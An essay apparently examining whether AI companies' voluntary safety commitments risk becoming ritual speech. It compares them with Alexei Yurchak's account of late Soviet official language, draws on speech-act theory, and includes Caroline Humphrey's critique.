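# When AI safety commitments become ritual speech rather than binding statements

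## What have AI companies promised, and when does a promise bind?

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, which the president called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Nobody announced a penalty for breaking it. AI companies have made public promises about the technology since the late 2010s. Most are voluntary, meaning that no law obliges the company to make them. Some are single sentences about fairness, while others run to twenty pages and set out which tests a new model must undergo and what the company will do if the results are bad.

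Companies may break their safety promises. A less familiar worry is that the promises will lose their meaning while everyone keeps making and receiving them. Anthropologists and historians have described something similar in the official language of the late Soviet Union, which people reproduced correctly but few read for its literal meaning. Such language can be called ritual speech. Using it correctly still has effects, but hardly anyone acts as if it matters whether the words are true or the promises kept. Whether AI commitments could become ritual speech depends first on what companies have promised.

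### From principles to frameworks

The earliest promises were lists of principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies had written 19, slightly more than government agencies had. The documents used very similar vocabulary, and 73 of them mentioned transparency or a related term, but they differed on what it required. Some called for disclosure of source code, others of how a system used data, and others of its limitations. Jobin and colleagues also noted that some people already suspected companies of using such non-binding policies to avoid regulation.

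Google published its AI principles in June 2018 in response to staff protests over Project Maven, for which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and dozens resigned. The principles set out seven objectives, which Google described as "concrete standards", and four kinds of application it would not pursue. The first objective was that AI should "be socially beneficial", which in practice meant that Google would proceed where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks, and only Google could say what it believed. The exclusions were firmer, because they ruled out weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people. An outsider who learned that Google was building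 a weapon could have said that the company had broken its word.

Five years later the US government took a hand. Seven companies accepted a set of eight commitments in July 2023, and eight more, among them IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

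- let testers inside and outside the company attack major new models in search of flaws ("red-teaming")
- work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images
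- publish reports on what new models can and cannot do
- prioritise research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

An outsider can check whether a report exists, but it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking the last promise. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House did not specify whether this threshold would rise as newer models came out. If it did, a company in second place might never have had a model in scope. The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

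At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a more demanding text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. The signatories included the large American developers, Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. If no safeguard could bring the risks below the threshold, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A note at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

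That is a real promise with a real condition. The wording is softer where it involves outsiders. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, and three of those uses qualify the use of outside evaluations, the advice of home governments on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential detail with those governments. Companies also had to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their adherence, "if at all". China's industry has a parallel pledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release.

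The safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised already had a precedent. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) had issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Such a framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A model that reached a given level of capability would require the matching level of security and safeguards. For example, a model would move up a level if it succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks, chosen as early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. The policy also had a pause clause, the part of a framework under which development or release stops if safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling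 and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe by its own rules. It expected these to be "difficult, binding constraints".

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve contained provisions for changing the framework later. The wording varies widely in firmness. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development", while xAI wrote of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks, found the commitments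 in general too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide or to determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Better wording already exists and most companies have not copied it, so an immature science does not fully explain the low scores.

Some of these promises are no longer purely voluntary. As Zhang and colleagues explain, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Each developer still writes most of its own framework.

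### What a promise does

In lectures at Harvard in 1955, published after his death as *How to Do Things with Words*, the British philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished saying something from doing something by saying it. "The van is outside" describes a situation and is true or false, whereas "I promise to bring the van on Saturday" creates a new obligation. People wouldn't call that promise false, but they might say it was "void, or given in bad faith, or not implemented", in Austin's phrase, reprinted in *How to Do Things with Language*.

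Austin called utterances that describe something constative and utterances that do something performative. He later came to distrust this division, since describing is also something a speaker does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)*, he settled on the view that every use of language has a performative dimension. It is therefore safer to say that one utterance has both a constative dimension, which is what it asserts or describes, and a performative dimension, which is what the speaker does by making it in the right setting. "Performative" in this sense does not imply "for show", since wedding vows are performative and usually sincere.

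An act of this sort needs an accepted procedure, the right people in the right circumstances, and correct and complete execution. If any of these is missing, the act is null and void, which Austin calls a misfire, according to EBSCO's *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin*, a reference summary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of somebody who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep and so has promised nothing. The speaker should also have the appropriate intentions and act on them afterwards. If the speaker doesn't, the act is defective but still succeeds. An insincere promise is still a promise, which is why the other person may complain about it.

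None of these conditions requires a promise to be definite. John Searle, who developed Austin's ideas into a more systematic theory, added that a promise must be about a future act of the speaker, but "we will develop AI responsibly" meets that condition. When a chief executive with authority to speak for the company signs such a sentence at a summit, in front of ministers, the promise is valid. It may also have considerable effects. Google's principles served as an answer to a staff revolt on the day they were published, before anyone could know how the company would apply them. But the sentence may lack literal content, meaning a statement of what the company will do, or of what is the case, that is clear enough for someone to tell later whether the company kept its word. A friend who says "I'll be there for you" has also made a promise, but hasn't committed to anything specific, such as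 helping you move.

### Four questions to put to a pledge

What a statement literally says doesn't settle whether it binds the speaker. A statement is binding if somebody can identify a breach and the breach has a consequence for the speaker, whether in law, in money, in reputation or through the organisation's internal procedure. The test is whether it is clear who must do what, under which condition, who judges, and what the consequence is. "If it isn't raining at eight I'll bring the van, and if I don't turn up I'll pay for the movers" passes in full, since anyone there can see whether it is raining. The main AI commitments do less well on this test.

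| Promise | Who must do what | Condition | Judge | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: be socially beneficial | Google weighs benefits against risks | Any project | Google | None that anyone could trigger |
| Google, 2018: no weapons | Google does not design or deploy them | None | Anyone who learns of the product | Reputation, staff protest |
| White House, 2023: publish reports | Company reports on tests and limitations | Significant new release beyond the frontier | Anyone, once the scope is clear | Reputation |
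| Seoul, 2024: pause clause | Company does not develop or deploy | Risks stay above the company's threshold | Mostly the company | Reputation |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause clause | Anthropic pauses scaling or delays release | Safeguards lag behind capability | Anthropic, by its own tests | Internal procedure, reputation |

Most of the commitments are weak in the last two columns. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, notes that Nvidia requires an independent committee to approve models with the highest risk score, but the example given of such a committee is Nvidia's own AI ethics committee. The report also found that outsiders had assessed compliance with companies' frameworks only to a limited extent, partly because most of the frameworks were recent, and partly because public information was scarce and there was no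 standard external audit.

How far a promise binds also depends on who may rewrite it. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Revision is reasonable when knowledge changes quickly, and the Seoul signatories promised to explain publicly any changes to their approach. But if a company can amend its promise alone, the promise binds only until the next version. Publication helps a little, because the old wording stays on record for comparison.

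Reputation, the consequence that recurs in the table, is a peculiar sanction. It works only if an audience notices the breach and minds.

### Lies, bullshit, cheap talk and ethics washing

That dependence on an audience separates ritual speech from lies and lying promises. A liar says what he believes is false, and someone who makes a lying promise does not intend to keep it. In both cases the words have a definite meaning, and the speaker wants the hearer to believe them.

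Ritual speech is closer to what the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in his essay *On Bullshit*, called bullshit, which is speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. His example is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance to make the crowd think he is a patriot, not to deceive them about American history. Plenty of corporate prose fits this description. But Frankfurt was describing an individual speaker who hides his indifference from his audience, whereas ritual speech depends on the whole setting. The audience is about as indifferent as the speaker, so there is little to hide, and the person who drafted the document may even have been entirely sincere.

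Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified by the receiver. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information when the interests of sender and receiver overlap enough. Two people who want to meet, for example, can arrange it by cheap talk. The cost of a message therefore doesn't determine whether people use its content. A safety framework takes months of expensive staff time, but it could still become ritual if nobody, inside the company or out, consulted it when making decisions.

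"Ethics washing" is an accusation about motive. Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, describes it as appearing to take an ethical anxiety about AI seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a British stamp of product quality). In 2019, Jobin and colleagues recorded a suspicion of this kind, that companies published principles to keep regulators away. Ethics washing works only if somebody believes the stamp, whereas ritual speech doesn't need to deceive anyone and can develop without anyone planning it.

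These categories can overlap in a single document, and motives are hard to establish from outside, but the distinction matters because exposure is a remedy for lies and does much less against ritual speech. A liar relies on people taking the words literally. A company that falsely promised to pause training would gain from the promise only while its audience took "pause" literally, and it would lose when a leaked record showed that training had continued. With ritual speech, the audience never expected the company's actions to match its words, so evidence that they don't match tells it nothing new. If a reporter had caught Google building a weapon in 2019, it would have been news, because enough readers and enough of Google's own engineers had taken the 2018 list literally.

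## How did Soviet official language lose its literal meaning?

In the 1970s, Soviet people saw the formula "Our goal is communism" everywhere, but most of them had stopped taking it literally by then, as Yurchak (2026) writes in *Исчезнувший горизонт* ("The Vanished Horizon"). Most newspaper readers in 1975 already knew that the Soviet Union was getting no closer to communism.

Alexei Yurchak, a Berkeley anthropologist who left Leningrad for an American graduate school in 1990, set out his account of late Soviet language in a 2003 article, *Soviet Hegemony of Form*, and a 2006 book, *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More*, which covers the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s. He started from the puzzle that almost nobody expected the Soviet Union to collapse, yet most people found, once the collapse was under way, that they had somehow been ready for it. He looks for "the conditions that made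 the collapse possible without making it anticipated" (quoted as an epigraph in Platt and Nathans's *Socialist in Form*, 2011) in the way people used official words, and does not try to say what caused the collapse.

### Letters, diaries and unreliable memories

Yurchak did his fieldwork in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. He interviewed people of his own generation, who had come of age in the last decades of Soviet rule. He also collected letters, diaries, and Komsomol speeches and reports that such people had written at the time. Nearly all of them had belonged, at least nominally, to the Komsomol, the Communist youth league.

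Yurchak trusted these papers more than memoirs written after 1991. He told the Estonian architectural historian Andres Kurg (Kurg, in *Interview with Alexei Yurchak*) that people who looked back from the 1990s tended to remember themselves as more opposed to the system than they had been. A reader can see the difference by comparing a memoir with what its author wrote in the 1970s, even in a private diary. Some of these writers were polishing their reputations, but Yurchak thinks most were not. Perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the later 1980s, had given people a new vocabulary for their lives, and they used it to describe a quiet distance from the state as resistance. A few people rejected that description. When an American art historian asked the artist Ilya Kabakov to describe his life as a dissident, he answered with some irritation, "I was not a dissident."

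The conclusion depends a good deal on the choice of sources. The documents from the period that Yurchak used don't fit very well with the account a reader would get from memoirs alone, that people had known all along the slogans were lies and had kept quiet out of fear.

Yurchak's own method has a weakness, though, since his interviews from the 1990s are recollections too. Reviewing *Everything Was For Ever, Until It Was No More* in the London Review of Books, Sheila Fitzpatrick, a historian of the Soviet Union, remarked that beneath its heavy theory the book is related to a favourite Russian genre, the "history of my generation". Yurchak also took part in some of what he describes, as manager of the Leningrad rock band AVIA. The letters and diaries are probably his most reliable evidence.

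### The missing editor

Soviet official language lost its literal meaning partly because of a problem as old as the state itself. The French political philosopher Claude Lefort argued that a modern ideology is presented as expressing a truth outside itself, but that this claim cannot be proved in the ideology's own terms. In Yurchak's Soviet version of Lefort's paradox, the party promised to free people completely by controlling them completely. Soviet schools taught that a good citizen was inquisitive and independent-minded, kept a diary, wrote poetry and criticised bureaucrats. The same citizen was expected to sit through endless meetings and endorse decisions the party apparatus had already made.

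Until the early 1950s, according to Yurchak, Stalin kept this contradiction hidden. He acted as an outside editor of the official language, correcting drafts, ruling on terms and explaining in print why one formula was right and another wrong. In 1950, for example, he announced in *Pravda* that the school of linguistics Soviet scholars had treated as the Marxist one was mistaken. Yurchak calls this metadiscourse, meaning public discussion of the correctness of official language by someone entitled to judge it from outside. Stalin's rulings could be absurd, and being judged wrong could be fatal, but they gave writers a standard for whether their wording was correct.

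Stalin died in 1953, and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced him three years later. Nobody replaced Stalin as the editor of official language. By the end of the 1950s, public discussion of how that language should be used had disappeared, along with any generally accepted standard for judging new texts.

An official drafting a speech in, say, 1965 knew that somebody might see any new phrase as a deviation from the party line, and there was no longer an authority who could approve it. So the official copied phrases that had already appeared in print without causing trouble. Colleagues who reviewed the draft removed whatever was still ambiguous or personal. The finished speech then became a safe source for the next official, who had the same worry. Over some years, this caution made the texts more alike, more predictable and clumsier, although nobody had decided to empty them of meaning.

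Yurchak called this process hypernormalization. Filipp's *Notes on*, a reader's notes on the book, quotes his definition, in which standardisation "became an end in itself". It produced fixed and cumbersome forms that people often did not interpret literally, and could not easily have done so. The change affected posters, parades and ceremonies as well as prose.

"Hypernormalization" has since acquired a looser sense, partly through Adam Curtis's documentary *HyperNormalisation* (2016). When Princeton University Press reissued Yurchak's book in March 2026, the publisher's description, reproduced in the London Review Bookshop's *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2026), described it as exploring "hypernormalization" in a system that seemed eternal. Martin, in *Word*, a short piece for the magazine *Kinfolk*, connects the term with citizens who kept acting as if the state worked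 while privately admitting that life no longer matched the official story. Yurchak uses the term more narrowly, for what happened to the form of the language, and leaves open what anyone privately admitted.

He called the resulting language "authoritative discourse," a term he borrowed from the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. Its special style sets it apart from all other kinds of language. People speaking in other ways have to take account of it but cannot change it. A Soviet engineer could quote a party resolution, build a report around it or nod while someone read it out, but could not suggest a better wording.

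### A sentence without an author

The chapter headings of the Russian edition, Yurchak's *Это было навсегда, пока не кончилось* (2025), list the features he found, from single words up to the plots of whole speeches. An invented sentence in the style of a newspaper editorial will show the main ones:

> The further strengthening of the collective's deep sense of responsibility for the fulfilment of the plan is an important condition of the growth of the people's well-being.

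The only verb is "is". Every action has become a noun: strengthening, fulfilment, growth. Linguists call this nominalization, and it lets a writer leave out who acts and when. "We will strengthen discipline by December" is a promise that a listener can check in January, whereas "the strengthening of discipline" includes neither a responsible person nor a deadline.

The noun phrases also contain presuppositions, which are claims that a sentence treats as already known. "Further" presupposes that the strengthening has already begun, and "the collective's deep sense of responsibility" presupposes that the collective has one. Someone who objected that this was not an important condition would have conceded both points. Presuppositions are hard to dispute because the speaker has not, strictly, asserted them.

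Finally, the sentence seems to have no author, since it contains no "I think" or "the committee has found". Yurchak regards this as the general principle of the style. Writers presented all knowledge as already established by others, so they stated even new facts in old terms, and speakers sounded as if they were relaying earlier texts.

Speeches followed a fixed plot as well. The speaker named some shortcoming, such as economic trouble or public apathy, and then called for more energetic use of the measures that had already failed to fix it. The speaker also urged people to show more initiative and creativity, but to keep their initiative under party control. The plot left no room for anyone to ask why the measures hadn't worked.

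### Raising a hand

At a Komsomol meeting, the chair reads a resolution written in official language and asks who is in favour. Everyone raises a hand, including members who haven't been listening.

Yurchak thinks that most members who raised a hand at the right moment were carrying out a vote, not expressing a view of the text. In his view, treating the gesture as a statement of opinion, "I agree with this resolution", which is its constative dimension, misdescribes what they were doing. It would mean that members who disagreed had lied and that those who weren't listening had said something they had no grounds for. The vote made the meeting valid, and the committee could report it to the level above. The members kept their good standing and the things that went with it, which might include a career, further study, a hobby group or being left alone with their friends. As with Austin's promises,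 the act counted whatever the person privately intended.

Yurchak adds to Austin's distinction the claim that the relative importance of the two dimensions can change over time. In the late Soviet period, reproducing texts and rituals exactly became more important than attending to what they literally said. Their wording no longer fixed their literal meaning, which became open to new interpretations. Yurchak calls this change the performative shift.

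Yurchak insists that the rituals had not become empty. Since the words no longer determined what people had to do, people could decide for themselves. A resolution on improving young people's cultural leisure might lead to nothing at one institute and to a jazz evening at another, and both committees could report in the same phrases that they had carried it out.

In the preface to the Russian edition, dated May 2014, Yurchak writes that courts in many recent Russian trials, especially political ones, carefully followed the official formulas, paperwork and courtroom ritual, but reached verdicts that had little to do with the literal meaning of the law. The performative shift can therefore do harm, because defendants in such trials go to prison after a correctly conducted ritual. Yurchak counts the courts among several resemblances between the late Soviet period and the Russia of the 2010s,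 but he warns readers to draw such parallels carefully and to remember what was peculiar to each period.

### Rock concerts as youth work

Komsomol secretaries, who ran the organisation's local branches, divided their duties into "pure formality" and "work with meaning". The formal part consisted of speeches, reports and anything else the plan required. Most secretaries had no special training and learned on the job how to do this part correctly. They also learned that doing it correctly let them also do the work they thought worthwhile.

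Rock music gives an idea of how much latitude people had. The authorities banned particular songs, so an organiser could infer that a band's other songs were allowed. Filipp, citing the book, also notes that Komsomol committees put on amateur rock shows as celebrations of Communist holidays, which gave critics less to object to.

By the late 1980s the arrangement was almost open. The state had authorised its ideological organisations, chiefly the Komsomol, to sponsor informal bands and theatres so that they could perform for money. Yurchak, who became the full-time manager of the band AVIA in 1987, told Kurg how this worked. The band organised its own concerts and tours, and the local Komsomol committee only wrote official reports describing them to the state as "Komsomol youth work". Yurchak says that an ideological institution of the state had in this way freed the band from the state.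 The reports allowed AVIA to sell tickets, tour Western Europe and release a record in Britain, while the state could see very little of what it played or earned.

It is hard to say whether the committee's reports were false, since the concerts took place and young people presumably went to them. If "youth work" had had a more literal meaning, a superior could have asked whether it covered a ska band with a brass section and human pyramids. By 1987 the phrase excluded hardly anything, which made it very useful in such reports. This is a late and extreme case, though. Yurchak says that the gap between official form and actual meaning existed in every period of Soviet history, and that the Komsomol and the party began to exploit it on purpose during perestroika.

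Some of the unplanned activity was much less endearing than AVIA. Learning to satisfy the form while doing something else was good preparation for business, and after the economic reforms of the late 1980s a number of Komsomol committees turned themselves into private firms and banks. Because the committees were ideological bodies, other state institutions saw little of the money they made. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, later one of Russia's richest men, started as a Komsomol leader.

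### Neither believers nor cynics

People could take part in the ritual and still believe in communism. Yurchak cites letters that a young man in Yakutsk, in eastern Siberia, wrote to a friend in Leningrad in the 1970s. He was a gifted mathematician and an active Komsomol member who read Marx and Lenin with real interest and complained that many party bosses had misunderstood communism. He also collected black-market recordings of King Crimson, Pink Floyd and David Bowie, and argued that the best Western rock belonged to the communist dream. Yurchak concedes that the young man may not have been typical. But the letters date from the period, and they show that one person could sincerely believe in communism, despise its officials and love music the state disapproved of, without feeling any contradiction.

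Less bookish people shared some of the official values too. Yurchak mentioned contempt for money and material gain in a 2022 interview with the news site Meduza (*It's impossible for the system not to change*). In his 2026 article, he points out that people who never gave communism a thought lived in a world where the state guaranteed housing, medical care and education. They could be ironic about the institutions and still plan their lives around them.

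Two small groups read official texts for their literal meaning. Activists believed the texts and pestered others to live up to them, while dissidents said they were false and often suffered greatly for it. Most people avoided both groups and found it slightly strange to treat the system's descriptions of itself as claims to check. They called one another *svoi*, "our own people", or just "normal". A normal person understood, for instance, that meetings had to include a certain amount of criticism, so somebody had to be criticized, and that this was nobody's fault.

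Yurchak argues that most such people were not cynics, because a cynic has decided that the ideals are worthless and uses the words for gain. Some Komsomol secretaries did fit that description. For others, dealing briskly with the formalities let them go on believing in the ideals and spend the rest of the week on work they considered socially useful. Both kinds filed much the same reports, so an outsider could not have used the documents to tell them apart.

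### Inside and outside at once

Yurchak calls this way of living *vnye*, Russian for "outside", though he means something closer to inside and outside at once. People who lived this way studied, worked, voted and marched like everyone else, but these activities had a somewhat different meaning in their lives from the one the state intended. He told Meduza that this was neither escapism nor a habit of hearing ideology as white noise. Some people went further and had as little to do with official meanings as possible, taking undemanding jobs, in boiler rooms for example, and using the free time for poetry, music or ancient languages.

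A group of Leningrad teenagers, later known as the Necrorealist filmmakers, staged odd pranks in public places, such as a mock fight on a building site, to see how passers-by would react. Yurchak agreed with Kurg that young people who kept out of politics in such ways were not simply apathetic, because doing so took active effort. In his view, people who distanced themselves by constantly insisting that politics did not interest them still had political effects. They helped reproduce the system by supplying votes and attendance, but also wore away its meanings because they contributed nothing more.

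He says that living *vnye* presupposes totalitarian control, under which people have to be loyal in form because there is no other way to live. He thought the idea applied only partly even to the Russia of the 2000s and 2010s, which still had some independent newspapers and opposition groups. It should apply even less to a company whose employees can resign and talk to reporters.

The humour of the period grew out of the same relation to official language. *Stiob* was a form of irony that imitated this language so faithfully that nobody could be sure whether it was mockery or support. The band AVIA made a stage show of it, with up to twenty performers in a mixture of Soviet parade, punk and military march. Party slogans called on people to work "towards the 70th anniversary of the Great October", and AVIA named a tour in honour of the 1,000th anniversary. The band sang beneath a huge official-style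 banner without mocking it, and showed more enthusiasm than any functionary ever had. Audiences found this hilarious or, in some cases, just peculiar. Yurchak says that the musicians also felt some warmth for the revolutionary ideals behind the slogans. Informal artists tended to consider open attacks on Soviet ideology banal and open support for it worse.

In an essay for the newspaper of the art collective Chto Delat, Yurchak calls the technique "mimetic critique" and contrasts it with the dissidents' method. Dissidents contested official statements, while the imitators showed, without saying so, that nobody needed to read those statements literally any more. Leaving this unsaid also limited what *stiob* could do. Many Komsomol committee members enjoyed such jokes and went on writing real official texts at work. Yurchak thinks the jokes helped to keep the system going because they kept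 everyone away from explicit analysis.

### When people began to read the words again

When Gorbachev became general secretary of the party in 1985, his speeches at first sounded like those of his predecessors. Following the usual plot, he named a shortcoming. But where a general secretary would normally have called for more of the same measures, he asked why they had not worked. He admitted that neither he nor the party knew, and he invited economists, other specialists and ordinary citizens to help find the answer. Yurchak, relying on a 1986 analysis by the political scientist Michael Urban, sees this as the first break in the closed structure. Anyone who answered Gorbachev would have to use some language other than the official one and would be judging the official one from outside, which reopened the position of editor, this time to anyone with expertise.

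By about 1987 metadiscourse, or public commentary on official language itself, was commonplace in newspapers and on television. That year an art magazine reported a survey on the main streets of large cities, in which most passers-by could not remember what was on the nearest propaganda board. The article said the posters had become invisible, because they were physically present but did not enter anyone's mind. People who had been walking past the boards for twenty years already knew this, but now a mass-circulation magazine could print it. In 1988 Komsomol secretaries even received instructions to drop the standard constructions from their speeches, use "fresh" terms and admit to "real problems".

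Ritual speech is supposed to survive exposure, and the Soviet version survived decades of it by dissidents, but it did not survive perestroika. Yurchak attributes the difference to who was speaking and what followed. A dissident who called the slogans false was an outsider, and normal people could dismiss the remark as typical of dissidents. When the general secretary asked whether the words were true, the question became part of official business, and people who had to attend meetings and vote now had to think about what they were voting for. The old arrangement depended on nobody in authority asking. Yurchak says that in the first years of perestroika the reforms did little damage to the state's institutions or laws but did damage the performative shift, which he considers the principle on which the late system ran.

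The reformers tried to keep Lenin from being questioned. A well-known poster showed him writing in a notebook beside a speaker's rostrum, over the words "Let Lenin speak!" Earlier leaders had also called for a return to the true Lenin, whom they said others had distorted. Yurchak told Kurg that the reformers went further and argued that all of Soviet history had distorted him. That implied that nobody knew what the true Lenin had thought, though the party had always justified itself by appealing to him. The party lost its prestige in 1988 and 1989, and members began to leave by the million. Andrei, a former Komsomol secretary, told Yurchak that he first welcomed the attack on the party's bureaucrats, then suffered as the party disintegrated, and slowly decided that the idea itself was at fault, with Lenin the last symbol to disappoint him.

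Yurchak thinks the Soviet system could have lasted much longer. He considers its apparent permanence partly real, since the unchanging forms gave people a stable setting in which to do other things. Gorbachev also had the impression that the system would last, and Yurchak argues in the 2026 article that this was why he felt able to start taking it apart in order to renew socialism.

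## Had people really stopped caring what the words said?

Yurchak drew most of his evidence from people who heard official texts or copied them for local use, and much less from the officials in Moscow who wrote the originals. Some of those officials argued about the wording for years. Caroline Humphrey (2008), in *The ‘Creative Bureaucrat’*, studied the memoirs of one of them, Georgii Smirnov. She accepts much of Yurchak's account but thinks he looked too narrowly at finished texts. She also counts drafts, deleted passages and arguments in meetings as official language, and there she finds people in the party who cared a great deal about what the words meant.

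Smirnov came from a poor family of Don Cossacks and began working for the Komsomol in the late 1930s. He rose to deputy head of the Propaganda Department of the Central Committee, whose staff ran the party from Moscow, and worked as an official almost continuously until 1991.

### Fights over drafts

Soon after Smirnov arrived at the Central Committee, he drafted a speech that quoted a *Pravda* editorial. He suspected something was wrong with the editorial, but at the regional committee he had just left, nobody questioned anything *Pravda* printed. His new colleagues laughed at the quotation and crossed it out. They told him that at headquarters, *Pravda* was good material to argue with but not the truth.

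The episode fits Humphrey's view that officials fought over substance mainly at the top and bottom of the hierarchy, while those in the middle copied. At the bottom, party lecturers had to answer audiences' questions, and stock phrases were little help. In his first year as a lecturer sent out from Moscow, Smirnov gave more than eighty talks to about 16,000 people, and he could never answer "I don't know". Someone asked why the party didn't build full communism in the Crimea, under the protection of the Black Sea fleet, and learn from the experiment. In 1962 officials had to explain a steep rise in food prices to people who had always heard that a planned economy kept prices stable or lowered them. Humphrey has far more evidence about the top than about the middle, though, so her account of the copyists is rougher.

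Smirnov's longest fight concerned Stalin's ruling that socialist society contained no contradictions and no class conflict. In the late 1950s Smirnov wrote a paper arguing that it did. This mattered in practice, because an official who accepted his argument could treat a riot as a product of socialism without having to blame foreign enemies. A well-known professor of dialectics gave him an "excellent" for presentation but rejected the substance. Then a new head of department, Ilichev, held a seminar on the paper, which caused a sensation. The department let Smirnov publish it, but only as his personal opinion, first in a Moldavian party journal in 1958 and five years later in the central press.

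From 1961 Smirnov also helped to draft a new constitution at Khrushchev's request. The drafting group proposed limited terms of office, elections for factory directors and university heads, and a right for citizens to take officials to court. It also wanted journalists to have access to information from state bodies, and called this openness *glasnost*, more than twenty years before Gorbachev made the word famous. The leadership shelved the draft. After Khrushchev fell in 1964, Smirnov asked when the work would resume, and Ilichev told him it was time to give up such "babyishness". The 1977 constitution did include the idea of *glasnost*, but the political scientist Archie Brown pointed out to Humphrey that nobody took it seriously there. About ten years later Gorbachev used the same idea and Soviet publications did become more open, so nobody could have told from the word alone whether it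 would lead to change.

Even a definition could endanger a career. In 1972 another official, Chernyaev, wrote a passage for a Brezhnev speech that extended the term "working class" beyond manual labourers. A hostile colleague found the same definition in the work of a French "revisionist". The department split into two camps, and frightened colleagues would not look Chernyaev in the face. He later called the definition a trifle and said he had refused to back down mainly out of pride. People can fight bitterly over wording because of rivalry or fear, without caring much whether it is true, and Humphrey says that departments sometimes rejected texts only because they were quarrelling with another department. But the colleague who wanted to ruin Chernyaev had to read the passage for its meaning to find something to use against him.

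Officials could find meaning in prose that few other people would have read to the end. In 1983 Yuri Andropov, then general secretary, published an article on Marx and "some questions of socialist construction". The title and the prose were wooden, but Smirnov found the article brave. He knew Brezhnev had declared that "developed socialism" had already been achieved, and he saw that Andropov was saying it had not. Readers who didn't remember Brezhnev's claim would have missed the correction.

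Some of Smirnov's memories support Yurchak instead. In 1964 Khrushchev read a long speech on ideology that the department had prepared, wiped his brow and said, "Now let's get down to business!" Smirnov complained that most leaders from Khrushchev onwards had little interest in ideology, and Humphrey agrees that their boredom coincided with increasingly formal texts.

### Where perestroika came from

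In Yurchak's account, Gorbachev broke the closed structure of official language, and new thinking could then enter. Humphrey reverses this order, arguing that most of the new thinking was decades old. Officials had proposed it, lost and tried again, until one of their own kind became general secretary and their ideas were adopted. Within two days of taking power in 1985, Gorbachev invited Smirnov back as an assistant. Smirnov had spent years in ill health and depression after his superiors pushed him out into academic work. When he accepted, he exclaimed, "We must save socialism!" Gorbachev replied, "We must save Russia!" Smirnov took some time to see the difference. He went on to oppose a multi-party system and privatisation, and Gorbachev eventually moved him to the Institute of Marxism–Leninism.

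Kristian Petrov's *Construction, reconstruction, deconstruction* (2008) supports part of this. He traced the concepts of the period, including *perestroika*, *glasnost* and "acceleration", and rejected the common view that they were clichés.

Smirnov's memoirs appeared in 1993 and 1997, so Yurchak's reason for distrusting later recollections applies to them. Humphrey allows that the openness of the 1990s may have encouraged Smirnov to remember himself as more enlightened than he was. She trusts him partly because he kept his old vocabulary and went on arguing against ideas that became popular during perestroika. But the dates of one episode don't fit. She links his paper on contradictions to a visit to Novocherkassk just after the army had bloodily suppressed an uprising there over price rises. Those price rises came in 1962, four years after he first published the paper, so the visit may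 have strengthened his view but cannot have prompted it.

Her findings limit Yurchak's theory more than they refute it. A Komsomol secretary in Leningrad could paste together a report without thinking about its meaning in the same week that two departments in Moscow fought over a single phrase. But that means the theory cannot describe the whole system, and it fits worst in the offices that produced the texts.

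### How much can language explain?

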